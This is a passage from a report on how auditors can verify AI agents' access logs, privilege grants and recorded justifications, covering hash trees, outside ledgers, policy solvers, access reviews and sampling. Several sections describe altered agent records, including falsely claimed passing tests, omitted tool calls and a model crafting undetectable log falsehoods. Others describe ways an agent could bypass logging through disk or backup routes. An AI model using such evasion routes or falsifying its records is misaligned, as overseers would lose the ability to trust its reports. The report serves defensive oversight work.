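Take a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. The logging software hashes them in pairs to get H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), then hashes those two values together to get a single value, the *root*. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry, the hash d and the hash H(a ‖ b). The auditor then does the following:

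1. Hash the entry to get c.
2. Join c to d and hash them to get H(c ‖ d).
3. Join H(a ‖ b) to that result, hash them, and compare the outcome with the root.

The two hashes that the operator sent are an *inclusion proof*. The proof's length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, according to the blog post *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). Each time the log doubles in length, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. Twenty levels have room for 2²⁰, or about a million, entries, so the proof for a log of that size is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain of the same length, an equivalent proof for an early entry could take 32 megabytes, even if it needed only one hash for each later entry.

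An inclusion proof also lets an auditor check one entry while seeing the others only as hashes, so a company could prove to a regulator that a single approval was logged without handing over the rest of the log.

A tree can also show that a log has only grown. If the four-entry log doubles to eight entries, the old root becomes the left half of the new tree. The operator sends the hash of the right half, and the auditor joins it to the old root and hashes the pair. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, the result won't equal the new root.

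Crosby and Wallach define a tamper-evident log as one whose operator is not trusted and must answer challenges from auditors. Auditors can demand proof that particular events are still in the log and that the present log is consistent with the one they saw before. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach measured rates of more than 1,750 logged events and more than 8,000 audits per second for their design.

### Checkpoints and transparency logs

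All these checks need an earlier head or root that the operator cannot change. A *checkpoint* is a copy of that head or root held by another party, usually with the time and the number of entries. The number helps an auditor detect when an operator has deleted, say, the last hundred entries of a chain, because the shorter chain still verifies.

An operator who sends out a checkpoint every midnight can remove any of that day's entries without trace until the checkpoint goes out. Sending one every minute shortens that period to a minute and adds little data, because a root hash is only 32 bytes. Checkpoints reveal tampering only if an auditor requests the proofs and uses them to compare the log with the stored checkpoints.

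Some operators publish their checkpoints, or the entire log, so that anyone can check it. The best-known of these *transparency logs* list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The log's operator responds to each submitted certificate with a signed promise to add it within a fixed maximum delay. Some browsers reject certificates that come without such promises, which makes an unlogged certificate close to useless. A company could copy this arrangement by having its training store block any write until it receives proof that the grant is in the log. The company would have to publish only the roots, not the grants.

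An operator can still cheat by showing one version of the log to some users and another version to others. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* says a server can "fork" its users in this way and describes the problem as unavoidable. Each version grows consistently, so every user's own checks succeed. If a company sent one series of roots to its internal auditor and another to a regulator, neither would notice until they compared the roots they had received.

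### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Crosby and Wallach's threat model assumes that the clients, the programs that submit events to the log, are trusted. When the client is an agent's harness, this is the assumption an auditor most needs to test. If the harness submits only three of the four writes an agent made, the log's hash tree will preserve those three but can't reveal that the fourth is missing.

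Zhao makes this limit exact by proving two corollaries of the "same records" lemma. The coverage corollary applies when, in every possible history of the period, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing any independent record that the decision rule uses. A sound rule then never returns SUPPORTED, because the same records would also fit a history in which the agent took the extra action and its harness did not record it.

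The integrity corollary keeps the same condition and allows the audited party to use signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of its own entries, but none of these can justify SUPPORTED. If the harness had signed its log of 12 June and sent the root to the auditor at midnight, the signature and root would be the same whether no third write had happened or one had happened and been left out of the log.

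In the email example in Zhao's chapter, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification, but it contains three emails, while the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. Nobody outside the company holds a checkpoint of the agent's log, so an insider could also have rewritten the whole chain. With a checkpoint, the auditor could rule out later rewriting, but the fourth email would still be missing from the log.

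If the storage service logs every write, its record removes the condition in both corollaries, because a hidden write would change that record.

### Comparing two records in both directions

In the June claim, the storage service is a *second writer*, meaning that it independently records the same events as the harness's log. An auditor can test completeness and occurrence together by *reconciling* the two records, which means comparing them entry by entry.

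Suppose the storage service logged writes to files A, B, C and D one afternoon, while the harness logged writes to A, B, C and E. Both logs contain four writes, so comparing totals would not reveal the discrepancy. If the auditor checks each entry in the storage log against the harness's log, they find that the harness omitted D. Checking in the other direction shows that the harness also added E, a write that the storage service never performed.

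The auditor needs to explain each leftover entry. The agent may have written file D outside its logged path, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the account, as in Zhao's email case. For file E, the harness may have logged a failed call as a success, or somebody may have invented the entry. Zhao's model rules out invented entries, but a real auditor has no reason to rule them out, because checking for them takes only one more pass over the same data.

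### What agent harnesses record in practice

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on software that people use to run coding agents. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no append-only log. The other three did, but the framework wrote the log and in one case also computed its checksum.

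A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. No person checked the judgements on this property, though, and two people who checked a sample of the other properties agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers had required in advance. The survey also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

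The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, one of the sixteen, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never produced, claiming that every test passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it protected whatever the harness wrote, whether or not it was true. This demonstrates the integrity corollary in a working program and extends it to additions.

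Records can be missing entries even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or uses an argument that the harness does not accept, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, without saving the reply or the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls and showed no sign of a gap. In total, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent (9%) were missing.

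Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The harness had refused the calls missing from SWE-agent's records, so no tool had run. An auditor checking only completed writes would lose nothing, but the records would not show everything the agent had tried to do.

### Whether readers notice an altered record

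A careful reader might spot an alteration that the record's own seal doesn't reveal. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change in each copy. They removed a message, rewrote part of one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added a fabricated message. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged the originals and altered copies separately.

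| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had a high detection rate because it flagged many records as altered, including two in five of the clean ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance between detection and false alarms, but even it would be of little use to an auditor who expects alterations to be rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 91% of the records it flagged would be false alarms.

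The researchers revised the script that made the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked it 61% of the time, so some traces remained. Both models would presumably detect clumsier alterations more often.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 5 of 13 honest records as unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those missing a reply (8 of 14). Claude flagged the invented paragraph in all 14 cases, perhaps because it described a test run for which the record contained no output. When asked only what had happened, Claude had quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report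 every time.

The three models that read the harness's records correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overestimated the share of quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to summarise an access log may therefore get a correct and useful summary along with unjustified assurance about how well the log supports it.

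### What an outside ledger found

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues logged both activities from outside the harness. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, while the test environment logged every process started and every file changed. A simple program then compared these combined entries, called the *ledger*, with the harness's own record and looked for text that appeared in one but not the other. Short lists of exemptions covered text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

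This comparison detected all 28 false aider records that had passed the hash-chain check. In the harder tests, the program received one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Test | Altered records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 115 held-out pairs in five record formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 of 115 with only those named beforehand |
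| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs with GPT-5.5 on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they fixed every rule before the records existed, which makes the result of zero false alarms in 140 records more convincing, though it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The rules were strict enough to detect mismatches, since all 199 clean records failed when the program compared each one with the ledger of a different task.

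The zero also covers only the search for additions and rewrites. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all because SWE-agent's records really were missing calls. In the later runs it flagged 6 of the 28 clean records from Cline, another harness, because Cline shortens long file contents. An auditor would have to learn how each harness keeps its records before treating every mismatch as a fault.

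One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness did not send that output back to the model, so it never went through the proxy. The process log can catch such a change by recording the program's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the program succeeded. To test this, the researchers modified a harness to give both the model and the record a false report of a passed test. The false text entered the ledger because it was sent to the model, but the exit codes flagged all 11 runs with a false report and none of 14 controls.

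An opponent who knows the rules can evade detection better than a script can. In one test, a model received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and was asked to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. The checking program caught all 65 falsehoods that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained that text. After a one-line fix that let each ledger entry account for only one message, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records.

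Copied entries are harder to detect in access logs than in conversations, because two writes by the same agent to the same file look almost identical. Without a unique identifier for each entry, the auditor cannot tell a real second write from a copy. The ledger also ignored text of fewer than 20 characters when matching, which excluded some complete commands.

An auditor can trust the ledger only as far as they trust whoever runs it. For the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A company that rents a model could use such copies as outside evidence, but a frontier developer running its own model is also the provider, so the copies would come from the party being audited.

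The experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen small coding tasks, with runs of at most seven minutes, all under a single operator. They did not involve grants, approvals or shared accounts. They are good evidence that a second record reveals faults that seals and readers miss, but they can't show how often such faults occur in a company's access logs.

### Who signs the record of an agent's action

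Several 2026 proposals would give each agent action its own signed record, often called a receipt. What a receipt can prove depends on who holds the signing key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent (the harness) signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot report a tool call that never happened without being detected. The receipts are of little use to an auditor who doubts the harness, because the harness holds the key. The design also uses a shared secret rather than a key pair, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one.

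*Agent Authenticator* (2026) moves the key to a separate component that must sign every call that needs a credential. When the component signs or refuses a call, it records the action, the agent, the person whose authority the agent is using, the target and the outcome. The record therefore includes refusals, which SWE-agent's record lacked. Each signed call carries the latest hash in the log's hash chain, so every service the agent contacts holds a checkpoint. The component also registers these hashes with an outside transparency service. It signs a "heartbeat" at regular intervals, so if an administrator switches it off, an auditor can detect the gap in the record, though not what happened during it.

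The service that receives an action can also provide evidence of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes confidential receipts attested by the receiver. In the running example, the receiver is the storage service, which doesn't need the harness's report to establish whether it performed a write.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed statement that links a change in a code repository to the logs of the agent sessions behind it. They say that a valid signature shows neither that the statement includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true, and that the signed format does not prevent deletion. To address deletion, they propose a gate that blocks a change from moving towards release if the evidence is missing. This gives the team a reason to keep the statement, much as browsers give websites a reason to log their certificates. But the gate cannot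 detect whether the underlying log was incomplete, and Kainan and Hershman do not report the system in operation. As a practical reason for concern about logs, they cite an independent review of OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### What a second writer costs

Computing overhead was small in Dai and colleagues' tests. The proxy added about a millisecond to a typical model call. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Storing only the changes would have used less space.

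The core of the system was about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. Keeping the harness away from the ledger took more care. The researchers gave the two writers separate database accounts and confined each run to a network whose only exit was the proxy. In one experiment, this confinement blocked a file that the harness normally downloaded, which shortened the model's answers and ended seven runs early. The researchers fixed the setting and repeated the test. A company that confines agents already working on its systems should expect more problems like this. It must also update the matching rules whenever a harness changes its format.

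Loss of privacy may be the larger drawback. A ledger of model traffic contains every prompt and reply, including any customer data, passwords or personal details in them. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipts, a related kind of agent log, can retain sensitive content and identifiers that link records together, and it calls for access control, data minimisation and limits on retention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests different views for different readers. An auditor would see policy versions and the scope of credentials, while someone affected by an action would see only the part that concerns them.

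Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the June claim, these are the account, the file name, the time, the outcome and the request number. The storage service probably logs most of them already, so keeping a second record of writes takes much less work and is less intrusive than keeping a second record of everything an agent says. The fuller record becomes worthwhile when the dispute is about what the agent said, for example whether it wrote the justification that its harness submitted.

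A company can follow deletion rules and still use a hash chain if it plans for both. In the ledger that Dai and colleagues built, each link depends on a hash of the entry's content rather than on the content itself. A company using that design could erase the content after a year, keep its hash, and still verify the chain. The auditor would have to check the content for discrepancies before it was erased. Hashes also protect short or predictable content poorly, since anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

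### Actions that bypass the second writer

A second log writer records only the activity that passes through it. In their main test, Dai and colleagues required connections to go through a proxy, and found no successful connection that avoided it in any of the 84 runs. Ordinary company systems have more access routes than that test setup. *Agent Authenticator* does not directly capture local actions that need no credential, such as editing a file on the agent's own machine. The agent's software can report these actions, but the record labels those entries as coming from that software, so a reader knows to trust them less.

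An agent with administrator rights on the training store's underlying disks could change a file without sending a request to the storage service. Neither the storage log nor the harness's log would contain the write, so the two logs would still agree. An agent might also be able to make such a change through a tool that restores backups or a maintenance account that several programs share.

To look for routes that bypass the logs, an auditor can list every account and machine that can reach the disks. The auditor can also compare the store's contents at the start and end of June with the logged writes. A changed file with no corresponding write would reveal a bypass even if every log agreed. This comparison would miss a file that an agent altered, let a training run read, and restored before the next snapshot. More frequent snapshots would leave less time for this, but preventing it would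 require removing the unlogged routes to the disks.

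## How can an auditor check that the recorded privileges are the ones in force?

Even an intact and complete grant log may not match the training store's current settings. This happened on 17 June, when the store accepted a write that no grant allowed. Security staff call this kind of mismatch *drift*. Most drift has ordinary causes, and comparing the log with the settings reveals only some of them.

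### Why the log and the settings drift apart

The two simplest explanations for the write of 17 June are a direct edit that nobody reversed and an automatic removal that failed. For example, if the job that ends expired grants crashed, the log would show an expiry time of 17:11, but the privilege would still be there the next morning.

An agent's privileges can change through groups and roles without any edit to the agent's own entry. If the group "index-repair" holds the role "store contributor", anyone who can add members to the group can give an agent write access to the store, and the group's membership may be recorded in another system with its own log. A role's definition can also change, and sometimes an outsider changes it. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally changed a ready-made policy in December 2021 so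 that its support service, which was supposed to see only metadata, had permission to read stored objects. A customer replaying its own grants would not have found this change.

Comparing the log with the settings will not reveal a leaked credential. If somebody copies research-agent-07's key, the store will accept writes made with the copy under the agent's name, and only the use records might show the misuse, through an unfamiliar source address. The comparison also misses a grant that never expires, because the log and the settings both still contain it after the work has ended.

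### Replaying the log to a date

To find the mismatches, an auditor can calculate which privileges should exist at a given moment and compare them with those that do:

1. Start from an earlier snapshot of the settings that somebody has already checked.
2. Apply every later grant, removal and expiry in order of time, up to the chosen moment.
3. Replace each role and group with the privileges and members it had at that moment. Call the result R.
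4. Export the live settings at the same moment and expand them in the same way. Call the result L.

The privileges in L but not in R have no grant behind them. Those in R but not in L are grants that never took effect, or that somebody revoked without a log entry. For write access to train-store-3 at 08:00 on 18 June, the comparison might look like this:

| Principal | Replayed log (R) | Live settings (L) | What to check |
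|---|---|---|---|
| research-agent-07 | No access; last grant expired | Write access, assigned directly | Manual edit, or failed removal |
| research-agent-11 | No access | Write access through "index-repair" | Who added the agent to the group |
| research-agent-04 | Write access until 12:00 | No access | Early removal, or a grant that failed |
| nightly-backup, an ordinary program | Standing write access since 2024 | The same | Whether the job still needs it |

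The auditor of the June claim has only the export of 30 June, and a replay to that date lacks the records of 22 and 23 June, which were lost. An unexplained permanent privilege on 30 June might come from a grant made on one of those days, so the auditor could not call it unauthorised. A checked snapshot taken on 24 June would give later replays a new starting point, but it would not show how the privileges already in it were granted.

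Snapshots of settings miss changes that are made and reversed between them, such as a privilege that an administrator adds at 22:40 and removes at 22:50. A log of every change to the settings records these, provided that the administrator can't switch it off. Exporting the settings also takes time, and a grant that begins partway through can produce a false mismatch, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for any entry that doesn't match before investigating it.

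Auditors need software to check which privileges are in force, because checking by hand is too slow. In *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023), people using the standard Windows dialog took an average of 14.47 minutes to look up one user's effective rights on ten folders. At that rate, checking a hundred users on the same folders would take about 24 hours.

Some limits depend on what agents have already done, so replaying the grants alone can't reproduce them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents with permission to buy one item between them. Once one agent has reserved the purchase, the other is no longer authorised to buy the item, even though its credential is still valid. An auditor would have to replay the purchases along with the grants.

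### Reasoning over all possible requests

Expanding roles and groups into a list works when each privilege is a simple pair of principal and resource. Cloud policies are more complicated because they contain wildcards, conditions on network addresses, and "deny" statements that override "allow" statements elsewhere in the policy. Searching the text for a dangerous pattern ignores these interactions, and an auditor can't test every request because there are 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses alone.

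Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an AWS tool that turns a policy into a logical formula which is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. Their example has two policies for reading the files of a university course:

- Policy X allows students to read the exam, and teaching assistants to read the exam and the answers.
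- Policy Y allows everybody to read everything in the course folder, but denies students the answers.

With p for the principal and r for the file, the formulas are:

X = (p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y = (r is in the folder) ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, a program called an SMT solver searches for a request that X allows and Y denies. There is none, so X is at most as permissive as Y. The reverse search does find one, because Y lets a stranger read the class roster and X does not. Whoever wrote Y probably thought only of students and assistants, and published the whole folder by mistake. Backes and his co-authors report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

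An auditor could use the same method on the training store by writing the replayed grants as one policy and the live settings as another. If the live policy is no more permissive than the replayed one, no request can succeed without a grant. Otherwise, the solver can supply a specific request to investigate. Repeating the check for every version of the settings in force during June would test the stronger claim that no agent *held* write access outside an approved grant.

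The drawback of Zelkova is that its user has to know what to ask. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service built on Zelkova, instead lists who has access. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain how it does so with a policy of three statements. The policy allows requests from network A or network B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The service reduces this to three findings:

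- Network A has access.
- Organisation 2 has access.
- Network B has access if the request comes from organisation 1.

The service starts with the broadest finding, "everyone", and splits it only where necessary. The findings cover every request that the policy allows, though they can overstate access slightly. Organisation 2, for instance, has no access through network B. On 165 of the more complex policies in a random selection from real use, the service took under 430 milliseconds per finding, with one exception at about 2.3 seconds. It runs again whenever a policy changes, and a user can archive a finding to mark the access as intended. An auditor should treat an archived finding as one person's decision, much like an approval, and ask who made it.

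Policy analysis is well suited to checking claims that a given kind of access can never happen. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company, built its own system on a general-purpose solver to show that its staff's accounts can never reach customers' data. Such a proof covers only the policies included in the analysis. In AWS, several types of policy can affect one request, and *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) mentions a newer tool that analyses them together. Policy analysis cannot show who holds a copy of a key, or whether the storage service enforces its settings correctly.

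### Trying the access

The auditor can test enforcement directly by using research-agent-07's credential to write a harmless test file after the agent's grant expires at 17:11. If the write succeeds, the privilege is still in force, whatever the log and settings show. A failed write shows only that this request was blocked at that moment, and the agent may still have another route to the same data. Sending the request directly is better than asking the agent to send it, because the agent can fail or decline for reasons unrelated to its privileges. The auditor should also record the test so that it doesn't look like another unexplained write in the storage log.

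*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) applies this approach to commercial agents from the user's side. The researchers granted an agent a few permissions, gave it tasks that needed them, revoked the permissions and repeated the tasks in a fresh session. They also compared the results with the product's menus. The menus and warnings shown to users were sometimes wrong about the privileges in force. In one case, the researchers had set email draft creation in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to "Needs approval", but the logged request indicated that no approval was necessary. In another, a warning implied that starting a new task would remove a permission from the old one, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again when restarted.

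Tests in a new session can also miss work already under way. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need longer to end its session. An auditor should therefore test a session that is already open as well as a new one.

### Access that outlasts its task

The nightly-backup entry passed the comparison because the log and the settings agree, but organisations often don't check whether software still needs its access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that organisations create service accounts and agents outside the process that tracks employees who join, move and leave. When an engineer resigns, the personnel department triggers the removal of the engineer's access, but nothing triggers the removal of agents' access when their project ends. The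 book recommends permissions for each task, credentials that expire in minutes, and reviews of software's access on the same schedule as people's.

Consent given to a long-running agent can stay usable after the situation that justified it has changed. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents for this problem and showed on three systems that an attacker could exploit it. Matching each permission more closely to the action reduced the exposure but did not remove it, because time still passes between the consent and the action.

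The available figures on how common lingering access is come from a 2026 report by Delinea, an identity-security vendor that surveyed IT and security staff. According to Help Net Security's article about the report, 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, and only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. The article gives no sample size, and Delinea benefits if readers worry about the problem. The figures make it plausible that lingering access is common, but I would not use them to estimate how common it is.

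### How carefully reviewers review

The usual remedy is the periodic review that NIST's catalogue calls for, often known as an *access review*, but reviewers seem to remove very little access. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, start from the problem that organisations give their members too much access. They write that reviewers "only marginally revoke" it, and they blame the reviews' poor usability.

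Better software may not be enough to make access reviews accurate. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews, who described difficulties with the number of privileges, their technical complexity, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers designed a new interface and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Efficiency helps when a list has thousands of entries, but accuracy matters more to an auditor.

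Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% came to approve more, and their comments suggested declining scrutiny more than justified trust. Reviewing privileges is a different task, but it also involves a long series of requests that are mostly fine. The paper suggests a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer, and an auditor could do the same for access reviews. A manager who confirmed 400 privileges in six minutes spent less than a second on each. The auditor could also add some obviously wrong entries to the review list, without creating the privileges, and count how many the reviewer rejects.

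Usage data can help an auditor. IAM Access Analyzer shows when a policy was last used and can draft a narrower one from recent activity, though *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the draft may be too strict. For example, an agent that restores backups might go a year without using its most important privilege, so the draft could leave that privilege out.

### Can software find excess privileges?

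For ordinary programs, software can estimate from the source code which privileges a program needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 open-source applications built from small cloud functions, and compared the permissions each application held with the ones its code used. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards explain much of the gap, since a single line can grant all 106 actions of AWS's main storage service. These applications come from public repositories, so a company's own systems may have more or fewer excess permissions.

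An auditor can learn much less from an agent's source code about which privileges it will need, because the agent chooses its actions while it runs. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can identify excess capabilities from a declared configuration alone. They collected 1,187 configurations from six sources, labelled with the capabilities each task did not need. They scored the methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of excess capabilities found).

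A method that flags every capability has perfect recall and scores 0.601. The researchers' scanner, which combines five rules, scored 0.654. It found 91% of the excess capabilities, and the two numbers together imply that only about 51% of its flags were correct, compared with 43% for flagging everything. The pooled score also conceals wide differences, which Zhao reproduced in a later run:

| Source | How the researchers got the labels | Flag everything | Five rules |
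|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Judgements by language models | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Judgements by language models | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Judgements by language models | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | Relabelled lists of user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | Declared capabilities that one run did not use | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | Excess capabilities added on purpose | 0.763 | 0.842 |

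The best score, 0.961 on injecagent, is the least informative because every configuration there lists the needed tool first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest would get a perfect score without reading any names or permissions. The sweagent labels are doubtful because a capability that an agent did not use in one run may be essential in the next. Zhao and colleagues regard only crewai and n8n as evidence about the methods themselves, but the language models that made the labels agreed least on those two.

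A language model that took no part in the labelling did somewhat better than the rules. It scored 0.695 and the rules scored 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both judged. Both methods could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they are not accurate enough to remove privileges automatically or to support a claim that an agent has only the access it needs.

### Sampling or checking everything

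Auditors often check a random sample instead of the whole list. Suppose a company's systems made a million grants to agents last year, and an auditor checks 60 at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all the grants is faulty, the probability of drawing 60 good ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.0487

The clean sample is therefore compatible with a fault rate as high as about 4.9%, or 49,000 faulty grants. For a manager who approved 300 requests by hand, the same rate would mean about 15 faulty grants. The auditor needs a sample of 299 clean grants to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%, which would still allow a thousand faulty grants.

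The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty grant in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 9.7%. The calculation also assumes that the grant log is complete. Privileges added by editing the live settings directly have no grant in the log, so the auditor has to draw a second sample from the live settings to find them.

Random samples are especially poor at finding rare but serious faults. If only one of the million grants lets an agent edit its own monitoring software, a sample of 60 has a 0.006% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check 950,000 grants for a 95% chance. Automated systems tend to repeat their mistakes, so it helps to sample from each approval rule. If 40 rules produced all the grants, checking several from each will probably reveal more than checking 60 chosen at random from all the grants, because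 most of those 60 may come from the two most frequently used rules.

Full reconciliation is better than sampling whenever software can decide each case. A computer can quickly match a million grants with the settings by request number. A million policy questions at 160 milliseconds each would take less than two days on one machine, leaving aside the slowest 1%. A claim about every case, like the one about June, requires full reconciliation. Sampling remains useful for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether a ticket called for write access to the whole store. An auditor can reconcile every grant by machine, then check by hand all the grants that carry dangerous privileges and a random sample of the rest.

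## How can a recorded reason be checked?

An auditor can establish which privileges research-agent-07 held, and when, by comparing grants with the live settings. This comparison doesn't show whether the reason in the request, "rebuild damaged index files", justified the access or was even related to it. There are several ways to check a recorded reason, and a reason that passes one check may fail another.

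### Four tests of a justification

1. *Existence*: the request record contains a reason.
2. *Agreement*: the reason is consistent with other records of the same events.
3. *Sufficiency*: the reason, if true, warrants the access requested.
4. *Motive*: the requester actually wanted the access for that reason.

For request 5531, which cited ticket TRAIN-418, the tests come to this:

| Test | What the auditor checks | Who can check it |
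|---|---|---|
| Existence | The justification field contains text and a ticket number | Software |
| Agreement | A person opened TRAIN-418 before the request, the ticket concerns train-store-3, and the agent changed only the index files it lists | Software, if the ticket lists the files in a fixed format; otherwise a reader |
| Sufficiency | The repair needed write access to the whole store for eight hours | A reviewer who knows the store |
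| Motive | The agent, or whoever instructed it, wanted to repair the files | Usually nobody |

Software can check that a reason exists by rejecting an empty field, though a single full stop might pass. Checking that the reason agrees with other records is much more useful, especially if the requester could not have written those records. If the agent had opened TRAIN-418 itself at 09:01, the match would show only that the agent had made the same claim twice. The agreement check would also catch a write to an unrelated file, which policy S-4 allows.

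Deciding whether a recorded reason justifies the access granted takes judgement. Damaged index files plainly justify some write access, but perhaps only to one folder for three hours. A company can write a rule for recurring cases and have software apply it, but someone must first decide how much access an index repair justifies.

Records usually can't confirm a motive, because different motives can leave identical records. Suppose the engineer who runs the agent wanted, for private reasons, to learn how the store is laid out, and used TRAIN-418 as a pretext. If the agent repaired the files and did nothing else, every log entry would be the same as in the honest case, so no sound rule could confirm the motive from those entries. Records can sometimes refute a stated motive, for instance if the engineer told a colleague in a chat message that the ticket was an excuse.

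This matters less for writes, because the auditor can see what changed. A read leaves the stored data unchanged, and the same read can be part of a repair or a theft. Most of the evidence on checking people's reasons concerns reads.

### Finding the reason in other records

Hospitals let many employees open patient records they have no reason to open, because overly strict rules could delay treatment and junior staff change departments as often as once a week. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) considered making staff type a reason for every access but judged this a large burden, so they looked for the reason in the hospital's database instead.

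An *explanation* here is a path through the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table lists Alice with Dr Dave, the path is one step long. Bob's appointment was with Dr Mike, so the path from Bob to Dr Dave runs through the department where both doctors work. An appointment between Alice and another doctor does not explain Dr Dave's access if no path leads from it to him. A single database query, or *template*, finds every access with the same kind of path. The method is in effect an agreement test that needs no stated reason.

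One week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Four handwritten templates explained 90% of these accesses. Three explained an access if an appointment, a visit or a document linked the patient to that employee, and the fourth did so if the same employee had accessed the same record before.

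That last template accounted for most of the explained accesses. The other three explained only about 11% of employees' first accesses to a record, largely because appointments name the doctor and not the nurses. To fill the gap, the researchers grouped employees who had opened the same patients' records during the first six days. On the seventh day, the groups and the handwritten templates together explained over 94% of all accesses.

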